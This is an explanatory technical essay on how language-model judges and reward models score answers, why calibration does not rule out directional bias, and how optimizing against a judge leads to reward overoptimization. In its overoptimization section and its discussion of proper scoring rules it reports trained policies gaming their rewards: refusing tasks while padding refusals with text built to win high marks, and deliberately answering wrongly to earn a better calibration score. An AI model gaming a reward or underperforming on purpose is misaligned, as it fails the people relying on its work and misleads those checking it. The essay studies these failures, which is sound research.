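# Why a well-calibrated judge can still steer a policy the wrong way

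## Judges, scores and the policies trained on them

A large language model writes by drawing one fragment of text after another, with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the text so far. It therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to any prompt. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward rather than by example, researchers call this distribution the policy. Training moves probability toward answers with high reward. Assigning those rewards can take more than a million grades in a single run, which is too many for human readers. Developers instead use a judge, which is a model or program whose scores they use to rank, select or train on another model's answers.

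The designer of a training run cares about true quality, meaning the probability that an answer is correct, or better than a rival answer, by the designer's standard. A judge's score estimates this probability. A judge is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80 percent of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. It has a directional bias if its errors favour some property of the answers, such as length or a confident tone.

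### What a judge returns

The simplest kind of judge takes one answer and returns a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses marks from 0 to 9 and averages them, weighting each mark by the probability the judge gives it. A judge that puts probability 0.6 on a 7 and 0.4 on an 8 yields a reward of 7.4. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge for coding agents, systems in which a language model edits software over many steps. The judge takes in the whole record of the agent's work and predicts a single word, YES or NO, for whether the agent solved the problem. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so it lies between 0 and 1 and can be read directly as the judge's confidence that the agent succeeded.

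Other judges compare two answers. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model receives the source code of two websites, with a record of an interaction with each, and picks the better one. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers ran every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time.

A verifier, in the strict sense, returns only pass or fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and sorts verifiers by what they compare an answer with. Some match the final answer against a key, some run a program against tests or a proof through a proof checker, and some are language models that compare the answer with a reference. Plain programs can be wrong too. For example, one that matches strings will reject 0.5 when the key has 1/2.

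Developers can turn yes-or-no verdicts into a numeric reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training on health questions, each with a list of weighted criteria. The judge gives a yes or no on every criterion, and the reward is the normalized weighted total.

### From preferences to rewards

Much of the data for training judges consists of comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to a prompt and picks one. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The usual bridge is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a hidden reward r and sets

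P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If readers prefer A to B three times out of four, the gap r_A − r_B is ln 3, or about 1.1.

A reward model is a judge that learns these hidden rewards. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the standard method, which is to take a language model, add a layer that outputs one number, and train the whole model to minimize the average of −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where w is the answer the reader preferred and l is the other one. The reward model in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, from October 2026, still uses the same loss.

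The formula uses only the gap between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the predicted preference, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The gap measures how reliably readers prefer one answer, which can be quite different from how much better that answer is. A small point of formatting on which 99 readers in 100 agree produces a gap of 4.6, while a serious factual error that only 60 in 100 notice produces a gap of 0.4.

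### Three ways to optimize against a judge

Best-of-n selection does not change the model's weights. The system draws n answers from the reference policy (the policy before optimization), scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores affects which answer is returned. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge adding the same constant to every answer's true reward gives wrong scores but still picks the same answer.

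Researchers measure how far a method has moved the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of answers drawn from the new policy. For best-of-n this is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and only about 10 for n = 60,000. This slow growth can understate how much the answers change. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a flaw that the judge scores above everything else. Best-of-n returns such an answer whenever one is drawn, which happens 15 percent of the time with 16 draws and 63 percent of the time with 100.

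Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves. In its KL-regularized form, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average score under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the price of moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. The problem has an exact solution,

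π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

in which s(x, y) is the judge's score for answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. The objective is the average, over the policy's own answers, of s − β ln(π/π_ref). Writing s as β ln exp(s/β) merges the two terms, and the average becomes β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, so no policy does better than π*.

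Suppose the same flaw appears in 1 percent of the reference policy's answers, and the judge scores those answers 0.5 above all the rest. With β = 0.1, the odds of 1 to 99 grow by a factor of exp(5), about 148, and the flaw appears in 60 percent of answers. With β = 0.5, it appears in under 3 percent. Unlike in best-of-n, the size of a score gap matters as well as its sign. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) concludes that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, and that two judges that rank every pair the same way can still produce different policies.

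Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a widely used way of running such training on language models. Earlier methods kept a second network, the critic, to estimate how good an answer one should expect for a given prompt. The critic was typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and GRPO does without it. For each prompt the policy produces a group of answers, often eight, and each answer receives an advantage:

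advantage = (its score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, within a limit on how much each step can change. If every answer in the group has the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. When the judge only compares pairs, Liu and colleagues score each answer by the share of comparisons it wins within its group.

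The division by the standard deviation has an odd effect. Suppose seven answers score 0.6 and the eighth scores 0.9. The eighth has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Now lower the eighth to 0.61. Its advantage is still 2.65, because the division cancels the size of the gap. A hair's breadth, if the judge awards it consistently, pushes as hard as a wide margin. (A variant that Gupta and Joshi mention, Dr. GRPO, drops the division.)

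The standard GRPO objective includes a KL penalty, but Liu and colleagues left it out by default because it brought no improvement, and the training runs in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* had no effective penalty either. For runs like these, the exponential formula is an idealization, useful mainly for showing which way the scores push the policy.

### Why optimizing is different from grading

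If the judge in the running example errs only on the flaw, it is right about 99 percent of the reference policy's answers and would look excellent when tested on a sample of them. Yet the optimal policy under its scores at β = 0.1 produces the flaw in 60 percent of its answers. A test on a fixed set of answers reveals each error only as often as it occurs in that set, whereas optimization makes high-scoring answers more common, whether or not they deserve their scores. This happens as long as the procedure keeps preferring high scores, even if nothing in it represents the judge's weakness.

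Shum and colleagues compared two judges that were almost equally good at picking a successful attempt out of many. One raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 percent and the other by 4.5. When they used each judge as the reward in reinforcement learning, the first produced steady improvement, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed. The second judge was worse calibrated and also worse at separating successes from failures across the whole range of attempts. The comparison shows that a judge's skill at picking successful attempts is a poor guide to how well it will work in training, but it doesn't show which defect caused the collapse.

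### Overoptimization

Reward overoptimization occurs when the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human and defined the "gold" score. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of these, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n it followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and initial policies, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b.

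They also worked out the effect of pure noise. If the score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, then true quality falls short of the score but keeps rising with it. This kind of noise therefore cannot produce the decline they measured.

Those experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, but results from Liu and colleagues suggest that better judges have not solved the problem. They used a much stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard, trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores, and used these judges to train three different policies with GRPO. With judges that gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached the maximum of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop. A KL penalty did not prevent it, although the penalty's effect seems to depend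 on the setting. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it held off the worst of the damage when a small judge graded school mathematics.

Judges that reasoned before marking looked much better at first, since the policies trained on them earned high gold scores. But when the researchers read the answers, they found policies that refused the task and surrounded the refusal with text designed to win a high mark. The gold-standard model gave these answers high marks too. Agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test set had done little to predict these problems. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, given a list of criteria, agreed with the gold standard slightly more closely than an 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (89.7 against 89.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet the policies trained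 on the larger judge still showed the usual rise and fall in gold score.

An imperfect judge does not make decline inevitable. Wahi stresses that the shape of the curve depends on how the judge's errors relate to the answers that optimization favours. Developers would like to know about those errors before training starts. Calibration is an appealing test because they can measure it on a fixed set of answers and report it as a single number. The question is whether a judge whose confidence is trustworthy also has a trustworthy influence on training.

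Shum and colleagues argue that a calibrated reward model "induces no systematic bias in the expected gradient", where the gradient is the direction in which training moves the policy. Gupta and Joshi's survey instead suggests that the outcome depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger its errors.

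## What it means for a judge to be calibrated

Whether calibration can protect a training run depends on what exactly it guarantees. Let S be the score a judge gives an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The judge is calibrated if

E[Y | S = v] = v

for every score v that it gives. The left-hand side is the share of correct answers among all those that score v. When the judge compares two answers, Y is 1 if people prefer the first, and S is the probability the judge gives to that outcome. A reward model fits the same definition once the Bradley–Terry formula has turned the gap between two rewards into a probability.

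Calibration is defined over groups of answers, so whether a judge is calibrated depends on which answers are in the groups. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) calls the requirement "local to a distribution, not an intrinsic property of the judge". For example, the same judge may be calibrated on easy arithmetic but overconfident on hard arithmetic.

Calibration is also separate from ranking. If you square all of a calibrated judge's scores, the ranking of every pair of answers stays the same, but answers that are correct 80 percent of the time now score 0.64. As Afrin and Shihab point out, a judge that ranks well can therefore have excellent or poor calibration.

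### The reliability diagram and ECE

Most of the theory comes from weather forecasting. The basic check, described in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), is to take all the days on which a forecaster put the chance of rain close to 30 percent, find the share on which it rained, and do the same for the other forecasts. Plotting these shares against the forecasts gives a reliability diagram. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the forecasts were too high. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early table of such shares, covering 85 forecasts. Rain followed only half of the forecasts that had put its chance at 80 percent or more.

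*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the same kind of table for a language model that compared 490 pairs of answers. The researchers asked the judge to state the probability that answer A is better, and separately read it from the probability the judge assigned to the verdict "A".

| Range of scores | Mean score, stated | A won | Mean score, from verdict | A won |
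|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

A won 61 percent of the time when the verdict implied near certainty (0.98 on average). Stated probabilities were closer to A's actual win rate, but A still won less often in the 0.6–0.8 range than in the range below it. Some of that unevenness may be noise, since 490 pairs is a small sample to split across five bins.

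Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces such a table to one number. Sort the N answers into bins by score, and let bin k hold n_k answers with average score conf_k, of which a share acc_k are correct. Then

ECE = Σ_k (n_k / N) · |acc_k − conf_k|

(The 2026 paper takes the plain average over bins instead, and gets 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for those from the verdict.)

Binning can hide miscalibration from the ECE. Suppose half the answers in the 0.6–0.8 bin score 0.62 and 78 percent of them are correct, while the other half score 0.78 and only 62 percent are correct. The higher-scoring answers are correct less often, but the bin adds nothing to the ECE because its average score and accuracy are both 0.70. Small samples, on the other hand, inflate the ECE. Afrin and Shihab tested on 24 answers at a time, in four bins of six. If a perfectly calibrated judge scored all 24 close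 to 0.5, chance alone would give it an ECE of about 0.16 on average. Afrin and Shihab treat the ECE as meaningful only in aggregate.

The theory uses a version of calibration error without bins, the average of |E[Y | S] − S|, which is never smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and the average score. For example, if a judge's scores average 0.8 and 60 percent of the answers are correct, its calibration error is at least 0.2. A gap of zero doesn't show that the judge is calibrated, because scores that are too high for some answers can offset scores that are too low for others.

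### A calibrated judge can be useless

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and a judge gives every answer a score of 0.5. The judge's ECE is zero, but its scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The forecasting literature often uses this example, usually as a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) calls this forecaster well calibrated "but clearly useless". *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart) objects to using calibration tests to identify experts, because a forecaster can always make their calibration score arbitrarily small. It recommends the Brier score instead.

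The Brier score is the average of (S − Y)², so lower is better. A judge that always returns 0.5 scores exactly 0.25 whatever answers it judges, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline. The eight open models that Afrin and Shihab tested first, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, did worse, averaging 0.414 across eight kinds of task before any adjustment. Brier's own version added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his numbers are twice as large. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19, while forecasting a 30 percent chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

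Brier also warned that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. One also has to know how often the forecaster uses each value, and the most useful forecasts are generally the extreme ones. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two considerations:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

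Write p_v for the share of correct answers among those that score v, and ȳ for the share of correct answers overall. Then

- reliability is the average of (v − p_v)²,
- resolution is the average of (p_v − ȳ)²,
- uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ),

where the averages run over all answers. The first name is confusing, since a calibrated judge has a reliability term of zero and a larger value is worse.

The proof starts with the answers that score v, whose average squared error is (v − p_v)² + p_v(1 − p_v). Over all answers, the first term averages to the reliability and the second to ȳ minus the average of p_v². The variance of p_v is the resolution, so the average of p_v² is ȳ² plus the resolution. The second term therefore averages to ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the resolution.

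Unlike the judge that always returns 0.5, a second judge gives half the answers 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The answers it scores at 0.9 are correct 80 percent of the time, and those it scores at 0.1 are correct 20 percent of the time, so it is overconfident by 0.10 at both scores. Its Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. The table adds two more judges.

| Scores given | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
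|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1, right 80% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 or 0.2, right 80% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1 or 0, always right | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Of the first two judges, the overconfident one is more useful. If a policy draws four independent answers, each with an even chance of being correct, and the system returns the one with the highest score, this judge raises the success rate from 50 to 76 percent. The constant judge leaves it at 50, and the policy would learn nothing from its scores in GRPO.

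The third row is the second judge with each score replaced by the success rate at that score. This gives a practical reading of Murphy's terms, and Siegert works out the general case in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. Reliability is how much the replacement improves the Brier score, here 0.17 − 0.16. Resolution is how much the corrected scores improve on a constant forecast of the overall success rate, here 0.25 − 0.16.

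Resolution has a limitation too, because it doesn't depend on whether the better answers get the higher scores. Suppose we swap the second judge's scores, so that answers it used to give 0.9 now get 0.1 and vice versa. Best-of-n would now pick the worse answers, but resolution is still 0.09 because the success rates at the two scores are still 80 and 20 percent. The reliability term, which measures calibration, does reveal this error of direction, because each score is now far from the success rate at that score. It rises to 0.49, which brings the Brier score to 0.65.

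Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, advise forecasters to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for a yes-or-no question means how close they come to 0 or 1. It depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes. In a calibrated judge, each score v equals p_v, the frequency of "yes" among cases given that score, so the variance of the judge's scores is its resolution. An uncalibrated judge can be sharp without being informative. If it chose between 0.99 and 0.01 by tossing a coin, it would be very sharp, but its scores would be unrelated to the right answers.

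The same paper shows how a pooled check can miss errors that are present in every forecast. For forecasts of a quantity such as temperature, a common test is whether a tenth of the outcomes fall below the forecast's tenth percentile, a fifth below its twentieth, and so on. In 2001 the meteorologist Hamill devised an imaginary forecaster who hands each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always half a standard deviation too high, another's are too low by the same amount, and the third's are too widely spread. The pooled record still departs from a perfect result by no more than a third of a percentage point.

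Averaging two calibrated judges can also produce one that is not calibrated, as DeGroot and Fienberg show with the two extremes in the table. The average of the always-right judge and the constant one is 0.75 for correct answers and 0.25 for wrong ones. This averaged judge scores every correct answer above every wrong one, but its ECE is 0.25.

### What a proper scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than state the probability they actually believe. It is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score qualifies. Suppose you believe an answer is correct with probability p and you state x. Your expected penalty is

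p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest at x = p. If the penalty were the plain distance between x and the outcome, shading the truth would pay. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 costs 0.42 on average and stating 1 costs only 0.30. Brier wanted a way of checking forecasts that gave the forecaster no reason to distort them. Someone who tries to beat his score by stating only zeros and ones, he wrote, "is fooling nobody but himself".

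Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gave to what happened, is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A judge that gives 0.99 to a wrong answer is penalized 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss.

DeGroot and Fienberg prove that every strictly proper score splits into a part for calibration and a part for what they call refinement. One calibrated judge is at least as refined as another if someone who sees only the first judge's scores could reproduce the second's by adding randomness. For example, a judge that gives 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half is more refined than one that gives 0.6 and 0.4 equally often. You can imitate the second judge by switching a random third of the first judge's scores to the opposite value, then relabelling every 0.8 as 0.6 and every 0.2 as 0.4, but you can't recover the first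 judge's scores from the second's by adding randomness. For many pairs of calibrated judges, neither is more refined, and then two proper rules can disagree about which judge is better.

This is why researchers who care about calibration often don't draw conclusions from ECE alone. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports ECE but relies on the Brier score and log loss, citing the constant judge as the reason. In its comparison of two judges built on the same language model, the measures happened to rank the judges the same way. On answers from the policy in training, one judge had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, and the other had 0.141 and 0.106.

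Proper scoring rules reward honest confidence when the outcome is outside the forecaster's control, as the weather is for a weather forecaster and the answer being graded is for a judge. A language model that answers a question and then states its confidence controls both. Suppose it can answer a question correctly with probability 0.6. If the Brier score is its only reward, an honest attempt brings an average penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence close to zero brings almost none. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and observed it on practical datasets. Adding a bonus of 1 for a correct answer removes the incentive. If p is the chance of being right, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p − p(1 − p), or p², which rises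 with p. But if the Brier penalty has twice the weight of the bonus, an honest attempt at a question the model would get right one time in five has an expected reward of −0.12, so failing on purpose scores higher again.

A good score also doesn't show which answers the errors fall on. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to a hundred answers and twenty of them are wrong. Its average Brier penalty is 0.16 whether the twenty mistakes are scattered at random or are exactly the twenty answers with a confident tone, because the formula uses only the score and the outcome. In the second case, a judge that noticed the tone could bring the penalty down to zero, but the 0.16 figure doesn't show that this improvement is possible. The variation in true quality among answers with the same score is called grouping loss.

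A forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated overall. But if wet days tend to follow wet days, the forecasts are too low after a wet day and too high after a dry one. Dawid noted that correcting a forecaster's calibration curve doesn't guarantee that forecasts and frequencies will agree on other selections of days.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes the quality of forecasts, which is how well they correspond to events, from their value to the people who use them. Proper scores measure quality. Training a policy is one use of a judge, and the judge's value for that use has to be assessed separately.

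### Other things called calibration

From here on, a judge is calibrated if its scores match success rates, which is also how Agnihotri and Kapoor use the word. It has several other meanings in work on judges, and a result about one meaning may not hold for the others.

Calibrating a judge often means bringing its marks into line with human marks. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, match the two distributions on a scale from 1 to 5. If 70 percent of the judge's marks are 4 or lower, and 70 percent of human marks are 3 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) also aligns the distributions, using a fixed set of 32 conversations. This alignment helps when comparing this year's scores with last year's, but it does little for choosing between answers. Across the methods that Subasic and colleagues tested,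 the median rank correlation with human marks was 0.494 both before and after the adjustment. A judge that assigned marks at random could also match the human distribution as closely as a good judge. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) avoids confusing agreement with people and calibration of the probabilities by measuring them separately.

Other papers use "calibration" to mean removing a bias, such as a preference for long answers. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found reward models that overrated the answers of certain language models, and corrected them until the predicted win rates matched the results of public votes. Unlike adjusting scores to a human scale, this correction can change which of two answers wins. It doesn't ensure that a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance, because it targets an average over many comparisons between two models.

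*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated" in another sense. To put all prompts on one scale, it defines an answer's calibrated reward as the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that it beats, with ties counting half. (*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) has a related aim with its "calibration context", an already scored example that it adds to the judge's prompt.) By construction, this kind of win rate averages 0.5 over the reference policy's answers on every prompt. But if only 5 percent of those answers are correct, scores that match success rates must average 0.05. The two requirements therefore contradict each other on any prompt where the reference policy's success rate isn't exactly 50 percent. The best of a set of bad answers can have a win rate close to 1 when a score that matches success rates would be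 close to 0.

Finally, some papers use the word "calibration" for resolution. *PRECISE* (2026) describes an ideally calibrated judge of search results as one that scores every relevant document close to 1 and every irrelevant one close to 0. It rates one model's calibration as excellent because nearly all the relevant documents scored at least 0.5 and most of the irrelevant ones at most 0.4. A judge that gave 0.6 to every relevant document and 0.4 to every irrelevant one would pass that check with no errors, but its ECE would be 0.4.

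## How a directional bias fits inside a calibrated score

A calibrated judge is right on average about the answers that share a score, but it can overrate some of them as long as it underrates others by the same total. If the overrated answers have something in common, such as length, the judge has a directional bias even though its calibration error is zero. In the example below, a judge gives 100 answers a score of 0.6 and another 100 a score of 0.4.

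| Score | Length | Answers | Correct | Success rate | Score minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | long | 60 | 24 | 40% | +0.20 |
| 0.6 | short | 40 | 36 | 90% | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | long | 40 | 4 | 10% | +0.30 |
| 0.4 | short | 60 | 36 | 60% | −0.20 |

Of the 100 answers scored 0.6, 60 are correct, and of the 100 scored 0.4, 40 are correct, so the ECE is 0. But the judge scores long answers slightly higher on average than short ones (0.52 versus 0.48), even though only 28 percent of the long answers are correct, compared with 72 percent of the short ones. Treating a score above 0.5 as a verdict of "correct" classifies 60 percent of the answers correctly. Calling every short answer correct and every long one wrong, without reading any of them, would classify 72 percent correctly.

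### A definition

Let Q be the true quality of an answer and S its score, as before. Let a be some feature of the answer, such as its number of words, or simply 1 for long and 0 for short, and let ā be the average of a over all the answers. The directional bias with respect to a is

B = E[(S − Q)(a − ā)]

A positive B means the judge tends to overrate answers that have more of the feature. In the example, ā is 0.5 and the judge overrates long answers by 0.24 on average and underrates short ones by 0.24, so B = 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12. When a share p of the answers have the feature and the rest lack it, B equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the judge's mean errors on the two groups. In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.12. When a judge compares two answers, the feature is a difference, such as the first answer's length minus the second's.

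We don't observe Q directly, but we can replace it with the outcome Y without changing B, because Y averages to Q. A set of correctly labeled answers is therefore enough to estimate B for any feature we think to measure.

Expanding the definition gives B = cov(S, a) − cov(Q, a). The first term measures how strongly the scores rise with the feature, and the second how strongly true quality does. In the example they are 0.01 and −0.11, so most of the bias comes from the judge not marking long answers down, although they tend to be worse, and only a little comes from a preference for them. Even a judge that gave every answer 0.5 would have a B of 0.11 on this set. If a cue is unrelated to quality, such as the order of two answers in a randomized prompt, the second term is zero and B measures only the judge's preference.

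### Errors that are easy to confuse with it

If the judge adds 0.1 to every score, B stays the same, because a − ā averages to zero. The uniform shift shows up instead as a gap between the mean score and the overall success rate. In *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, Kull and Flach (2015) call the loss due to this gap the adjustment loss. Subtracting the gap from every score removes this loss, which lowers the Brier score by 0.01 if the gap was 0.1. Kull and Flach complain that some authors call a classifier calibrated when only its average score is right.

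The same habit in a pairwise judge can be a uniform shift or a directional bias, depending on how the comparisons are recorded. Suppose a judge scores the answer shown first 0.1 too high. If S is the probability that the first answer wins, every score is 0.1 too high, so the habit is a uniform shift. If S is the probability that answer A wins, where A comes from the model whose name comes first alphabetically, then A's position varies from pair to pair and the habit is a directional bias with respect to position. *A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), a study of biases in language-model judges, orders the answers by a fixed rule of this second kind.

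An overconfident judge's error depends on the score, with high scores too high and low scores too low. A reliability diagram shows this error, which can also make B differ from zero. The overconfident judge in the previous section gave scores of 0.9 and 0.1 to answers that were correct 80 and 20 percent of the time. Suppose that 70 percent of its high-scoring answers and 30 percent of its low-scoring answers are long, and that length makes no difference to the success rate at either score. The long answers then have a mean score of 0.66 and a success rate of 0.62, and B is 0.02. Changing the scores of 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.2 brings B to zero. No such correction exists for the judge of the 200 answers, because each of its scores already equals the success rate at that score.

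Random error is harder to separate from directional bias, because B alone doesn't do it. A judge with a lot of random error responds weakly to quality, so it also responds weakly to any feature that goes with quality, and B picks this up. The way to tell them apart is to look at correct and incorrect answers separately. If all of a judge's error is random, long and short answers that are correct will have the same average score, and so will long and short answers that are wrong. For the 200 answers the averages are:

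| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Being long adds 0.07 to an answer's score whether or not the answer is correct. A wrong long answer scores as much on average as a correct short one.

### Grouping loss

The Brier score of the example is 0.24. Part of this comes from the judge's treatment of length, and Kull and Flach's decomposition of proper scores isolates it. Let C be the success rate among answers with the same score, so that C = E[Q | S]. Then

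Brier score = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[(Q − Y)²]

The first term is the calibration loss, which Murphy called reliability. The second is the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same score to answers of different quality. The third is the irreducible loss, which remains even if the judge's scores always match the true quality.

To prove this, we square both sides of S − Y = (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y). The cross terms average to zero because Q − Y averages to zero for any given answer and C − Q averages to zero at any given score.

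In the example the calibration loss is 0. At a score of 0.6, the true quality is 0.4 for 60 answers and 0.9 for 40, so its variance is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. The variance at 0.4 is the same, which makes the grouping loss 0.06. The average of Q(1 − Q) gives an irreducible loss of 0.18, and 0 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24. (Kull and Flach use Brier's original scale, on which these figures are twice as large.)

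This calculation treats all the answers in a row of the table as equally likely to be correct. If the questions are arithmetic, each answer is either right or wrong, so Q is 1 or 0. The irreducible loss is then zero and the grouping loss is the whole 0.24. Length still accounts for 0.06 of it, and the rest comes from differences between answers that length doesn't capture.

A reliability diagram can't show any of this because it plots C against S, and C is already an average over all the answers with a given score. In a second set of 200 answers, 60 percent of those scored 0.6 and 40 percent of those scored 0.4 could be correct regardless of length. This set would have the same diagram, ECE, resolution and Brier score as the first, so one has to look at the answers themselves to tell the two sets apart.

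Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. Suppose a calibrated classifier assigns a group of patients a 60 percent risk of cancer, and 60 percent of them have it. The group could still consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20 percent do. High accuracy doesn't rule this out either. They construct a calibrated classifier that makes the best possible yes-or-no decision in every case, although none of its probabilities is correct.

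### Measuring what a score hides

Since the true probabilities are unknown, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take the cases with roughly the same score, divide them into regions by their other properties, and compare the success rates of the regions. The variance between regions is part of the grouping loss, while variation within a region goes undetected. A decision tree chooses the regions on one half of the data, and the other half supplies the success rates. Two corrections are necessary. Small regions differ by chance, which inflates the estimate. Wide score bins inflate it too, because they mix cases to which the classifier gave different scores. (The same bins make the calibration error look smaller.)

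They tried this on 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The test images were 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, and recalibrating them did not reduce it. After recalibration, one of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated overall but still strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on another. The two parts seemed to differ in type of rendition and realism. On ImageNet's own validation images, the classifiers had little or no grouping loss. A language model that matched questions to topics had no detectable grouping loss on the five topics used to fine-tune it, but clear grouping loss on five others. None of these models was a judge of answers, but the results suggest that a calibrated score can have more grouping loss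 on cases unlike those the model learned from.

### How much bias there is room for

For a calibrated judge S equals C, so the grouping loss is simply the average of (S − Q)². This limits the directional bias. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root mean squares, so

|B| ≤ (standard deviation of a) × √(grouping loss)

For the 200 answers, the limit is 0.5 × √0.06, or 0.122, and B is 0.12, so the example has almost as much length bias as its grouping loss allows.

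The limit tightens as the scores approach true quality. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, suggests calling the grouping loss an "information gap", since it measures what one could have learned from the case but the score leaves out. From his formulas it follows that

variance of Q = resolution + grouping loss

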